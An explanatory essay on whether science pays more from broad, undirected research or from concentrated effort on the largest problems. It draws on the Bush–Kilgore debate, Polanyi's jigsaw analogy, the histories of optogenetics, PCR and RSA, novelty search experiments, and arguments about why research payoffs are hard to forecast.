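# Broad, undirected research or concentrated effort on the largest problems: which pays more, and why scientific payoffs are hard to predict

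## What exactly is being compared?

Every society that pays for science has far more possible projects than its researchers and budget can support. Two views of how to choose among them have competed since at least the 1930s. The first is that science serves people best when researchers follow many paths out of curiosity, including paths with no visible use, because nobody can tell beforehand which will matter. The second is that some problems are so much larger than the rest that talent and money should go to them first. Supporters of the two views often talk past one another because they disagree both about how many paths to follow and about whether anyone should aim them at a goal.

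The comparison involves both breadth and direction. A research portfolio is the set of projects that a funder, a community or the world supports at one time, and its breadth is the number of different problems or approaches it covers. Concentrated effort means putting a large share of people or money into one problem or a few. Investigators choose undirected research for its scientific interest, with no practical goal from a funder. People choose directed research because they expect it to help solve a stated practical problem.

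All four combinations exist. A charity that pays ten teams to try ten rival approaches to one disease has a broad and directed portfolio. It is broad in approaches but not in problems, so "broad" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which is being counted. The American wartime drive to mass-produce penicillin was concentrated and directed. *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (Flexner, 1939) describes a broad and undirected example, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which Flexner directed. Mathematicians, humanists and economists worked there on whatever they liked, and when a Harvard professor asked about his duties, Flexner replied that he had none, "only opportunities".

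Research can be concentrated in one large project without being directed at a practical goal, as it sometimes is in particle physics. The historian Kevles, in *The Crisis of Contemporary Science*, recounts how Congress voted in 1989 to build the Superconducting Super Collider, a $5.9 billion proton accelerator in a tunnel some 52 miles around, near Dallas. Its supporters promised industrial and medical by-products, but they wanted it in order to learn about elementary particles. The project ended in 1993. One could object to its lack of a practical goal, which is a complaint about direction, or to its use of money that could have paid for thousands of small physics grants, which is a complaint about breadth. Someone making the second objection might still support research driven by curiosity.

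The usual terms in this debate, "basic" and "applied", blur the second distinction. The standard definition of basic research comes from the engineer Vannevar Bush, who ran the American wartime research office. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) wrote that it "is performed without thought of practical ends". But a funder can have practical ends when the scientist has none. Kevles quotes a Defense Department directive that treated basic research "as an integral part of programmed research committed to specific military aims", which made the work basic in content but directed in purpose. *What Kind of Research Do You Do?* (2026), a forum in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses a proposal by Heather Douglas to replace the two terms with six categories, including mission-directed and curiosity-based research.

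The answer can also depend on who is choosing. A single researcher can rarely pursue more than a few problems in a working life, so some concentration is unavoidable and the choice is which problems to work on. (The mathematician Richard Hamming's advice to work on important problems is meant for individual researchers.) Research as a whole can still be broad if researchers choose different problems. Suppose 500 researchers each take on a different long shot with an independent 1 per cent chance of success. Each will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 per cent. A funder can support more work than one researcher can do, but only part of the world's research. A small foundation can put all its money into one neglected approach without narrowing the world's portfolio, because others cover the rest. But if every foundation follows the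 same reasoning to the same approach, the world's portfolio becomes narrow without anyone intending it.

### Payoffs and margins

The payoff of research is the benefit it later produces. Different studies measure it by citations, patents, new drugs or human welfare, and a result on one measure may not hold on another.

Payoffs are often very unequal. Suppose a funder gives $1 million to each of 100 projects. Ninety produce nothing of value, nine produce benefits worth $2 million each, and one produces $500 million. The total is $518 million, or about $5.20 for each dollar spent, and one project accounts for 97 per cent of it. The other 99 projects cost $99 million and produced $18 million. Payoffs are called heavy-tailed when a few projects yield most of the total benefit, as here. An auditor who drew ten of the projects at random would have a nine-in-ten chance of missing the most valuable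 one, and would probably report that the programme was failing.

These numbers are not quite enough to justify breadth. A funder who backs ten of the hundred at random can still expect $5.20 per dollar on average, though the return is less reliable. A funder who could spot the winner beforehand should put all the money into it. For breadth to raise the average payoff as well, some further condition must hold, and the one usually proposed is that returns fall as more effort goes into one place.

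The marginal return is what one more researcher or one more dollar adds, given what others are already spending. Suppose disease A kills a million people a year and has 1,000 researchers, while disease B kills 100,000 and has ten. Suppose also that each doubling of a field's staff cuts deaths by 1 per cent. Doubling the staff on A takes 1,000 newcomers and saves 10,000 lives a year, or ten per newcomer. Doubling the staff on B takes ten newcomers and saves 1,000 lives a year, or 100 per newcomer. The next researcher would therefore save ten times as many lives by working on B. This result depends on the assumption about doubling. If a field makes no progress until it has a few hundred people and an expensive laboratory, a few newcomers to B will achieve nothing.

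Estimates of marginal returns are scarce. *Taking Stock*, Sampat's review of research on American medical funding, reports a 2019 estimate by Azoulay and colleagues. They used windfalls in the grant system of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, to isolate the effect of extra money. Another $10 million led to 2.3 additional private-sector patents. By a rough calculation, about half of this effect came from patents on diseases outside the main area of the institute that funded the research. A benefit to a field or problem other than the research's target is called a spillover. Sampat notes that patents are a limited measure of health, since many of the improvements NIH seeks do not show up in them.

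### The case for leaving scientists alone

Flexner built his essay around a conversation with George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who planned to spend his fortune on education in useful subjects. When Flexner asked him to name the most useful worker in science, Eastman chose Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner answered that Marconi was "inevitable" and had supplied little more than the last technical detail. He gave the credit to James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the theory of electromagnetism in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected the waves in 1887 and 1888, and said that neither had thought about practical uses. From this and similar stories, Flexner concluded that most of the great discoveries that later benefited humanity came from people who wanted only to satisfy their curiosity, and that administrators should therefore "let them alone".

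He admitted that this would free some harmless cranks and waste some money, but held that the gains from one science like bacteriology far outweighed all the waste. He chose his cases by starting from successes and working backwards, which shows that useless-looking work can prove useful but not how often it does. He also overstated his case. He wrote that the benefits of bacteriology could never have come about if its founders, among whom he named Louis Pasteur and Paul Ehrlich, had had use in mind. Yet a few paragraphs later he praised Pasteur for drawing theory out of the troubles of brewers and vine-growers, and Ehrlich for his dogged pursuit of a treatment for syphilis. These examples are still consistent with a more modest thesis, that practical attacks succeed once people unconcerned with practice have built up enough knowledge. Part of his case did not depend on payoffs, since he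 expected useful results from his Institute but refused to defend it on that ground.

Bush needed an argument that would persuade taxpayers, and he had a rival in Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia. Blevins (2020), in *NSF and postwar US science*, traces their quarrel to Kilgore's 1942 and 1943 bills for a federal office to fund and coordinate research. Bush sent him a 12-page letter of objections. By the end of the war, according to Kevles, Kilgore wanted federal research to serve social purposes such as helping small business, controlling pollution and providing cheap rural electricity, with part of the money distributed by region. Partly to head him off, Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to ask for a report on postwar science. The White House released the report on 19 July 1945, and an allied senator, Warren Magnuson, introduced a bill based on it the same day. Kilgore,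 who reportedly felt "double-crossed", introduced his own bill the following Monday.

Bush argued that new products and treatments draw on a stock of general knowledge, which he called scientific capital, and that industry would not replenish it because basic research is not commercial. He thought it a statistical certainty that some fraction of basic projects would turn out to be very useful, but he also thought that nobody could reliably predict what any particular project would yield. Progress against heart disease and cancer, in his view, would probably come from discoveries in unrelated subjects. He therefore wanted the government to fund basic research and scientists to choose what to study. His argument supports funding a broad range of research and also opposes directing it. It assumes something close to the heavy-tailed pattern described above, although Bush gave no figures for how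 large the useful fraction was or how the benefits were distributed.

He supported direction in some cases. Once basic research had turned up a new drug, he thought government coordination could bring it to patients far sooner, and he cited penicillin as an example. Kilgore, for his part, supported basic science. In the Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *National Science Foundation* (1946), his subcommittee called support for all the basic sciences "the primary need" and put the freedom of the individual scientist first among its principles. By then the two sides were closer than their reputations suggest. According to the National Science Foundation's own history, they still disagreed about patents, geography, the social sciences, the balance of basic and applied work, and who would control the agency.

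The compromise took five years and survived a presidential veto. Blevins notes that Congress gave the National Science Foundation $225,000 for its first year, while the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission held 90 per cent of a federal research budget of $1 billion. Kevles judges that the system still worked much as Bush had proposed, because the military listened to leading academics about what was worth studying. Many scientists were therefore free to follow their interests, even though the budget had a military purpose.

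In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi offered an explanation of how thousands of scientists, each following a private interest, could add up to an efficient whole, which neither Flexner nor Bush had explained. He asks the reader to imagine a group of helpers who must finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. Dividing the pieces equally among them fails, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. Giving each helper a full duplicate set works little better than having one good solver alone. The method that works is to have everyone work on the same puzzle in sight of one another, so that each time one helper fits a piece, the others can see what has become possible. If a single authority directs the group, it can do no better than that one person's judgement. Polanyi argued that scientists are in the helpers' position and follow one another's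 progress through publication. He compared the process to a market, with published results serving the function of prices.

To show that the uses of research are unpredictable, he told a story about his own failure to predict one. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC panel to name a technical application of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one. The atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Nobody could have foreseen this use when Einstein began work on relativity, but by the time of the broadcast some people foresaw it very well, and a large directed programme was already building the bomb.

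Polanyi concluded that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it". He also cited a British attempt, begun in 1945, to have the Royal Society list neglected subjects for universities to take up. He sat on one of the committees and found its list vague and trivial, and the plan faded within a year or so. One failed exercise, described by a participant who had opposed it from the start, is weak evidence that shaping science is impossible. His jigsaw analogy is a stronger argument, but it concerns who should choose the research and does not guarantee breadth. Polanyi wanted money to move towards the "growing points" of science and away from exhausted fields, which could well narrow the range of research. He also set aside the large amount of research in industrial and government laboratories. And the helpers in his puzzle want to finish the whole picture, so someone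 who urgently needs one corner of it can't be sure that anyone will work there.

### The case for starting from needs

The case for concentrated effort starts with the diseases that kill the most people. Roosevelt wrote to Bush in November 1944 that one or two diseases killed far more Americans each year than had died in battle during the whole war. Bush attributed 45 per cent of deaths to cardiovascular disease, broadly defined. Kilgore's subcommittee reported that heart and blood-vessel disease, tuberculosis, arthritis, and nervous and mental illness together caused well over half of all deaths, yet none of them had ever had a comprehensive programme of coordinated research.

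Polanyi listed three things that make a contribution scientifically valuable: its accuracy, its importance to the wider system of knowledge, and the intrinsic interest of its subject. He did not include the number of people a problem hurts. A community that rewards its members by these standards will serve the largest needs only when they happen to coincide with the most interesting puzzles. Critics of this arrangement want publicly funded research to be accountable to the public. The historian Jessica Wang, quoted in JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace*, describes Kilgore's allies as wanting democratic political will to set the new agency's goals. Sampat reports that later campaigners for research on particular diseases made a similar complaint about NIH. They argued that scientists ran its review process for the benefit of science, and that only targeted funding could bring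 health considerations into it.

This case can hold even though research is unpredictable, because a planner need not foresee which project will succeed. It requires only that research near a problem be somewhat more likely to help with it than research chosen without regard to it. If one need is a hundred times larger than another, even a modest tendency of this kind matters a great deal. The planner must also consider marginal returns, since a huge problem may already have all the researchers it can use, but that is a reason to direct research more carefully. Bush and Polanyi can resist this conclusion only if the tendency is very weak or if direction damages research enough to cancel the gain.

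The NIH patent estimate poses a problem for both sides. About half of the effect fell outside the funding institute's main disease area, which is a large share for anyone who hopes to direct research. But NIH now has 27 institutes and centres, and if funding had no tendency to produce results near its target, we would expect much less than half of the effect to fall inside that area. The targeting was also loose, because most NIH money goes to projects that investigators propose themselves.

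## How can research that looks pointless lead to a breakthrough?

Results from a subject with no visible use can contribute to one with a large use through at least four mechanisms, which can also produce spillovers like those in the NIH patent estimate.

A finding can become the missing part of a later invention when the inventor knows what the part must do but not where to look for it, and someone working on an unrelated question has already described it. A tool or method built for one purpose can also serve another. For example, an instrument that records tiny electric currents works the same way whatever the recordings are for. Ideas from distant fields can combine. A hundred findings make 4,950 possible pairs, and one more adds another hundred, so the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of findings. Nearly all of the pairs are worthless, and the people who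 know the two halves of a good one seldom read the same journals. Past research also leaves trained people, databanks and frozen samples that someone with an urgent need can use at once.

All four mechanisms work better when research covers many subjects, but none of them requires researchers to be free of practical aims. Directed programmes also leave behind tools and trained people. The mechanisms therefore support breadth more strongly than lack of direction. Defending undirected research in particular requires showing that it found something useful where nobody with a practical goal would have had reason to look.

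### Algae and nerve cells

In October 2026, the Nobel Assembly awarded that year's prize in physiology or medicine to Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel for work on optogenetics (*The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2026*, 2026). Researchers using this technique put the gene for a light-sensitive protein into chosen nerve cells, then use flashes of light to make those cells fire or stop them from firing. Before optogenetics, researchers could see which cells were active during a behaviour but could not tell whether those cells caused it, according to Karolinska Institutet's *The discovery sheds light on the brain’s mysteries* (2026).

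Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026) traces the technique to a simple question about how a single-celled green alga can swim towards light without a brain. *Premio Nobel de Fisiología o Medicina 2026* (Torres-Fernández, 2026) likewise presents the prize as an example of what can come from curiosity. The participants' own accounts support much of this but also describe a deliberate search for a tool.

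Biologists had studied the alga's response to light since the nineteenth century. In 1980 the physicist Kenneth Foster proposed that its light sensor was a rhodopsin, a relative of the pigment in animal eyes, but other specialists did not grasp the claim's importance (Hegemann and Nagel, 2013, *From channelrhodopsins to optogenetics*). In 1991 Hegemann and a graduate student, Hartmann Harz, reported the electric currents that light triggers in the alga. They had recorded the currents with a suction pipette, a method other scientists were using on the light-sensing cells of cattle. The current appeared so quickly that Hegemann's group suspected the sensor and the channel, a pore that lets charged particles into the cell, were a single protein. They spent years trying to purify it but failed.

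A second line of work began with a microbe that lives in very salty water. *From microbial membrane proteins to the mysteries of emotion* (Deisseroth, 2021) recounts how the German biochemist Dieter Oesterhelt went to San Francisco on sabbatical to learn electron microscopy, with a travel award from the German Science Foundation. In 1970, while running a routine control experiment for a colleague, Oesterhelt saw the microbe's purple membrane turn yellow when he added a solvent. He followed this up and found bacteriorhodopsin, a protein that uses light to pump protons out of the cell. In the 1990s, Nagel and Ernst Bamberg put its gene into frog eggs to measure how voltage affects the pump.

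The two lines of research came together in 2001. Suneel Kateriya, in Hegemann's group, found two promising sequences in a databank of the alga's genes, and Nagel tested them with the frog-egg method. Both coded for channels that open in light. Hegemann and Nagel named them channelrhodopsins, showed that one of them also worked in human kidney cells, and suggested using it to control other cells. Both men were at one time Max Planck researchers (Max-Planck-Gesellschaft, *Congratulations to Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel on the 2026 Nobel Prize*, 2026), and the Max Planck Society is funded mainly by German public money. The two wrote in 2013 that they had not expected their work to interest readers of a medical journal.

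Meanwhile, people who studied the brain were looking for such a switch. In 1999 Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, wrote that he hoped light might one day control chosen types of nerve cell, though he called the idea "rather farfetched". *The Birth of Optogenetics* (Boyden, 2011) describes how Boyden and Deisseroth, then students at Stanford, began discussing the problem in spring 2000. They first considered attaching magnetic beads to channels in the cells. Boyden then turned to light-sensitive microbial proteins and wrote to a specialist for the gene for one that worked at the brain's salt levels. The gene was sent to Deisseroth, but Boyden had a thesis to write, and the project lapsed.

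Another laboratory made nerve cells respond to light in 2002 with three genes from the fruit fly, but the response was slow. *Two Decades of Optogenetic Tools* credits such early systems with making neuroscientists receptive to the approach. When Nagel and Hegemann published their second channel in 2003, Boyden saw its potential. Deisseroth obtained the gene from Nagel in March 2004. On 4 August, Boyden shone blue light on a nerve cell that carried the gene. It was the first cell he tried, and it fired in response. The paper reporting this result appeared a year later, and several other laboratories published similar results within months.

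This case involved all four mechanisms. The channel was the missing part, the frog-egg method served a purpose its users had not planned, the work combined two distant fields, and a databank held the sequences before anyone knew what they did. It also meets the stricter test for undirected research, because nobody who wanted to control nerve cells in 1980 would have paid for studies of swimming algae. But Boyden and Deisseroth had been looking for such a tool for four years, and Deisseroth, a psychiatrist, wanted physical explanations for his patients' symptoms. They also had some luck, since the protein needs a form of vitamin A that the mammalian brain already contains.

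Boyden adds that his laboratory later found that a bacteriorhodopsin, the first of these proteins to be characterised, could silence nerve cells reasonably well, so neuroscientists might have used such proteins "decades ago". The knowledge had been in print since the early 1970s, but nobody with a use for it had tried it. The benefits so far are mostly scientific. Torres-Fernández writes that optogenetics has helped to explain the causes of many neurological diseases but has not yet become a treatment.

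### Hot springs and copied DNA

In the 1960s the microbiologist Thomas Brock studied life in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park, funded by the National Science Foundation. UW-Madison, where he later taught, quotes him as saying he wanted "a simple system" for basic research in microbial ecology. Microbiologists had usually searched for heat-loving bacteria at 55°C, according to the Encyclopedia of Life, and Brock found that many kinds would not show up at that temperature. Brock and Freeze (1969) described one that they had grown at 70 to 75°C in *Thermus aquaticus gen. n. and sp. n., a Nonsporulating Extreme Thermophile*. They found it in several Yellowstone springs, a Californian spring and hot tap water.

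Brock's bacterium became valuable because of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a way of copying a chosen stretch of DNA. Kary Mullis devised it in 1983 at Cetus, a Californian biotechnology company. The user heats the DNA to about 95°C to separate its two strands, then cools it so that short pieces of DNA called primers attach at either end of the target. An enzyme called a polymerase then builds a matching strand for each one. Every round doubles the number of copies, so 30 rounds can turn one molecule into 2^30, or about a billion. Mullis's team first used a polymerase from a gut bacterium, but heating destroyed it, so somebody had to add more by hand for every round. The polymerase from Brock's bacterium, known as Taq, survives the heat, so a machine can run the whole process with the enzyme added only once.

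Biomol's *The Discovery of Thermus aquaticus* reports that Brock's papers attracted biochemists in universities and industry who wanted heat-resistant enzymes, and that one group isolated Taq in 1976. Mullis conceived PCR in 1983 without Taq, and the Cetus team added the enzyme about two years later. Biomol merges these two steps by giving 1983 as the year Taq became the cornerstone of PCR. Cetus was trying to develop commercial products, and the first published use of PCR, in 1985, was a test for the mutation that causes sickle-cell anaemia.

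Brock's work had no practical aim, but it greatly improved a practical invention, PCR. Without his bacterium, PCR would still have existed, but it would have been slow and laborious. Other researchers later found heat-stable polymerases in other microbes, and some of these enzymes copy DNA more accurately than Taq does. Someone would probably have found a suitable enzyme eventually, although the search would have been harder if nobody had shown that bacteria could live at high temperatures.

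### Prime numbers and secret messages

The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory, the study of whole numbers, and that nobody seemed likely to for many years, a prediction that held for more than three decades.

The mathematics was already old. In 1640 Pierre de Fermat, a French judge who did mathematics in his spare time, was studying perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors. He found that if p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler, who was paid by royal academies in St Petersburg and Berlin, extended the rule to numbers that are not prime.

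Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages used to have to share a secret key first. Around 1970, James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, concluded that this was avoidable in principle. In 1973 the agency hired Clifford Cocks, who had been studying number theory at Oxford, and he soon found a practical method. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of a public key in 1976. A year later, after months of failed attempts, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks, now called RSA after their initials. The National Science Foundation and the US Office of Naval Research supported their work.

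In a toy example, the owner of the key picks two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, a stranger computes 4^3 = 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The owner uses a private exponent, 7, to compute 31^7, then divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. This recovers the original message because 3 × 7 = 21 is one more than a multiple of (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, the condition Euler's theorem requires. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private exponent. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and in 1977 nobody knew a fast way to recover such primes from their product.

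Cocks is the clearest example of how a stock of trained people helps, since GCHQ had the problem before it had anyone who could solve it. The people who took the final step again had a practical aim. They also needed electronic computers, because the arithmetic was impractical without them.

RSA rests on results that were some two centuries old, and it needed hardly any of the number theory of Hardy's own time, though popular versions of this story often treat it as a vindication of pure mathematics in general. A later family of codes, based on elliptic curves, draws on more recent mathematics. RSA shows that undirected work can become useful after a very long wait, but this is little help in deciding how many number theorists to employ.

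### A search that ignores its goal

In all three cases, the early work looked little like what it led to. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley think this is normal for ambitious discovery. They devised an experiment, published in 2008 and extended in 2011, to show how badly a search can go when it is guided only by signs of progress towards its goal.

Lehman and Stanley started from an evolutionary algorithm, a program that generates a population of candidate solutions, scores them, makes slightly altered copies of the best scorers, and repeats. The score, called fitness, usually measures how close a candidate comes to the goal. They instead scored each candidate by how much it differed from earlier ones, and called the result novelty search. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) describes novelty search as an ordinary evolutionary algorithm in which only the fitness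 score is replaced.

The candidates in their main experiment were small neural networks, each of which steered a simulated robot through a maze for a fixed time. Novelty depended on where the robot ended up. The program measured the distance from that point to the end points of its nearest neighbours, drawn from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots, and took the average:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, y₁) + d(x, y₂) + … + d(x, yₖ)]

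Here x is the robot's end point, y₁ to yₖ are the k nearest other end points, d is the distance between two points, and k was 15. A robot that stopped where many others had stopped scored close to zero, while one that reached an empty corner scored highly and left more descendants. The archive kept old places from counting as new when the search returned to them.

The rival program rewarded robots for ending close to the goal. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) points out that this distance doesn't account for walls, so a robot stuck in a dead end beside the goal can score better than one halfway along the right corridor. In the hard maze, the robot has to move completely away from the goal to reach it, according to *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022).

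Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, while the goal-seeking program solved it in 3 of 40. A third program, which selected robots at random, solved it in 4 of 40, so rewarding progress worked no better than random selection. In an easier maze, both novelty search and goal-seeking usually succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials. Novelty search does not always work so well. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, it solved a "very hard" maze in 39 of 50 runs and an "extremely hard" one in 24 of 50, even after the experimenters had tuned the number of neighbours.

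Lehman and Stanley generalized from these results in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They call the intermediate results on the way to a discovery stepping stones, and argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal rarely resemble it, so someone who ranks projects by how close they seem to the goal will reject the ones that matter. One of their examples is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. Stanley bred a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien's face. When researchers gave a program some of the site's best pictures as targets and rewarded it for getting closer to them, it generally failed to reproduce them.

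### From mazes to laboratories

If a committee in 1990 had ranked projects by how close they were to controlling nerve cells, it would have put research on how algae swim near the bottom. In that respect science can resemble the hard maze. But the experimenters built the maze to mislead a program that judges progress only by straight-line distance to the goal. If the program had measured distance along the corridors instead, heading for the goal would have worked well. The experiment shows what happens when a search has a bad measure of progress, and people with a practical goal often have a better one. Boyden knew in 2000 that he needed a protein that would sit in a nerve cell's membrane, respond to light and work at the brain's salt levels. These requirements led him to the right family of proteins before anyone had found the channel he eventually used.

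Lehman and Stanley would reply that scientists don't know in advance which paths lead to the goal. This is a fair answer for the earliest steps but a much weaker one for the later steps. In 1980, nobody knew what algae used to sense light, so Boyden's list of requirements could not have led anyone to them. The optogenetics case suggests that signs of progress become more reliable as the goal gets nearer.

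Novelty search also relied on some knowledge of the goal. Its designers measured novelty by the robot's final position, which is what matters in a maze. If they had counted new patterns of wheel movement instead, the program might have bred robots that kept finding new ways to spin on the spot. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* warns that the measure of novelty must suit the problem. Scientists who reward "interesting" work face the same difficulty, because a field can keep producing new results that lead to nothing important.

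Novelty search also succeeded partly because the maze was small and enclosed. A search that keeps visiting new places in such a space will eventually find the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall so that robots could wander into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only about one run in twenty, hardly better than the goal-seeking search. The space of possible research projects is surely closer to the open version. Trials in the simulation also cost almost nothing. A successful run of novelty search in the hard maze took about 35,000 trials on average, and no funder can pay for 35,000 three-year projects to reach one result.

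Human judgement may make up for some of this. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes an experiment in which six people watched the robots, picked behaviours that looked promising and could ask the program for new variations on them. Novelty search needed fewer trials to solve the mazes with their help than without it. Picking promising behaviours is also closer than novelty search alone to what scientists do when they choose a puzzle because it seems likely to lead somewhere. The experimenters expected critics to object that the volunteers could see the path through the maze. This is a strong objection because scientists can't see in advance which steps will lead to a discovery.

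Novelty search both removes the goal and spreads the search widely, so the maze results alone can't show that removing the goal is what helped. Later programs separate these two changes by rewarding both novelty and performance, which preserves many different approaches while still favoring those that work. A funder can similarly back a broad range of projects while keeping a goal. The goal-seeker's failure in the hard maze is evidence against backing only the projects that look closest to success.

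### The projects that nobody remembers

People still argue for undirected research mostly by telling success stories. The chemist Mattanjah de Vries (2026), in *U.S. is likely to lose its edge in scientific research*, opposes cuts to American science by tracing the hospital MRI scanner back to quantum mechanics, and modern electronics to the early physics of solids. He concedes that the vast majority of fundamental research leads to nothing practical but argues, as Bush did, that nobody can know beforehand which projects will succeed. This is a good reason not to require each project to promise a practical use, but it doesn't show that the successes repay the cost of the failures.

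Like Flexner's cases, these stories start from successes and leave out failures, so they can't show which kind of research is more likely to succeed. Suppose a historian examines 100 breakthroughs and finds that 80 grew out of undirected research and 20 out of directed research. If funders had paid for 9,000 undirected projects and 1,000 directed ones, all at the same cost, an undirected project had a 0.9 per cent chance of leading to a breakthrough and a directed project had a 2 per cent chance. If the numbers of projects were reversed, the same 100 breakthroughs would mean chances of 8 per cent and 0.2 per cent. Even systematic counts of where useful results came from have this weakness if they start from successes.

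Anyone tracing a breakthrough backwards can also choose where the chain begins. Every modern device draws on both curiosity-driven research and earlier practical work. One could trace optogenetics to nineteenth-century botany, or to the makers of microscopes and lasers. Torres-Fernández complains that the Nobel Prize leaves out many people whose work the winners depended on, including whoever found the channel genes in the databank. If the credit belongs to dozens of contributions, it is a mistake to compare the whole benefit with the cost of only one.

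Success stories can also overstate a finding's role. John Eng, a doctor at a veterans' hospital in New York, reported in 1992 that he had found a hormone-like substance in the venom of the Gila monster, a desert lizard. It led to the diabetes drug exenatide, approved in the United States in 2005. The weight-loss drug Ozempic, which many people have heard also came from the venom, is a modified form of a human hormone that acts in a similar way. Eng made his discovery while screening venoms for new hormones, not while studying lizards for their own sake.

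The value of a discovery also depends on what would have happened without it. If someone else would have made it three years later, the first discoverer's contribution is the value of having it three years sooner. By this measure, the goal-directed steps in these histories look less important than they first appear, because several laboratories were close behind Boyden and Deisseroth, and Cocks had found RSA four years before the team at MIT. Far fewer people did the slow work on the light sensor of algae, and if Hegemann had given up, the wait might have been much longer. This is a better argument for undirected research than the fact that its results are surprising, though it rests on a few cases that are famous because they succeeded.

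These histories leave out what else the money could have done. The funds that supported work on algae could have gone to other microbes that nobody has examined, to a vaccine trial, or to something other than research. If they had, any resulting discovery would now be a success story, and few people would notice the absence of optogenetics. Comparing broad research with concentrated effort would require the average benefit per dollar of each, including the failures. We can't calculate that from a collection of successes.

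## Why are payoffs hard to predict, and how well do experts do?

Bush and de Vries both defended broad support for science by arguing that nobody can know beforehand which projects will succeed. If that were literally true, a funder that chose proposals at random would do as well as one that read them. A funder that can predict success well also has less reason to back many projects. Some thinkers have argued from principle that forecasts of research must fail, while others have examined grant records and citation counts to see how often they do.

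### Discoveries and uses that do not exist yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the most general argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories that claim to foresee the course of history. He argued that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, and that none can therefore predict history, which the growth of knowledge influences. He wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow" (quoted in naimisha_forest's blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*). A column in the online magazine Mises Wire explains that anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it.

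Popper's argument works against forecasts that state what a discovery will be. Nobody in 1980 could have written down the sequence of the algal channel that later made optogenetics possible, because writing it down would have been the discovery. But a funder seldom needs to know that much. In 1999 Crick described what a light-driven switch for nerve cells would do without knowing what it would be made of. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to predict the weight and density of gallium, four years before a French chemist found it. A funder can also judge that one proposal has a one-in-five chance of working and another a one-in-fifty chance, and Popper's argument doesn't rule out such estimates. The argument also doesn't support either side of the debate about direction, since it applies equally to a physicist following a hunch and a team looking for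 a vaccine.

*Uncertainty and Technological Change*, by the economist Nathan Rosenberg, looks mainly at inventions that already work. Rosenberg says that patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered to communications. In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, which used lasers, could carry 40,000 in 1988, and those of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

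The lawyers' view was reasonable for its time. A laser is useless to a telephone company without glass fibre that can carry its light over long distances, and the fibre of the early 1960s could not. Rosenberg argues more generally that the value of one invention often depends on another that may not exist yet. Around 1949, Thomas Watson Sr, the president of IBM, rejected the idea that there would be a large market for computers. Rosenberg thinks Watson was not far wrong about the computers of the day, such as the ENIAC, which had 18,000 unreliable vacuum tubes and filled a room. Watson failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

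Suppose each possible use of a new device needs four other inventions, and each of these has an even chance of arriving within 20 years. Each use then has a 1 in 16 chance of becoming practical in that time. If there are 50 such uses and they are independent, the chance that at least one becomes practical is 1 − (15/16)^50, or about 96 per cent. An expert could therefore be nearly certain that the device will prove useful but have very little idea which uses will become practical.

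Experts have also misjudged whether a device could work. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft was impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. According to Rosenberg, within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

Rosenberg calls the problem "ignorance" rather than uncertainty, meaning that decision-makers often lack even a slightly informative estimate of the odds. His evidence is too thin to support that claim. He describes it as anecdotal, and he chose many of the most important inventions of the twentieth century, which are the ones people were most likely to have underrated. Concorde, the supersonic airliner he mentions as a financial disaster, might be an example of an overrated invention. Some people also made better predictions than others. Marconi, whom Eastman had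 considered the most useful worker in science, expected radio to carry private messages for navies, newspapers and shipping companies, while David Sarnoff, who later led the radio company RCA, imagined it bringing news and music into every household.

Unforeseen uses are also common in directed work. Engineers built the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and it later powered factories, trains and ships. Doctors first used beta-blockers for two heart conditions and now prescribe them for more than 20 disorders.

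### When most of the value lies in rare successes

Heavy-tailed payoffs also make forecasting harder because a sample of past projects, like the auditor's sample of ten, will often miss the rare successes. Even a large sample can mislead someone who compares two fields. Suppose that one project in a thousand succeeds in one field and two in a thousand succeed in another, with every success worth the same. In a sample of 500 past projects from each field, the better field will show more successes only about 47 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the two will tie or the worse field will look better. By contrast, if the people of one country were clearly taller than those of another, a sample of 500 from each would usually be enough to show it.

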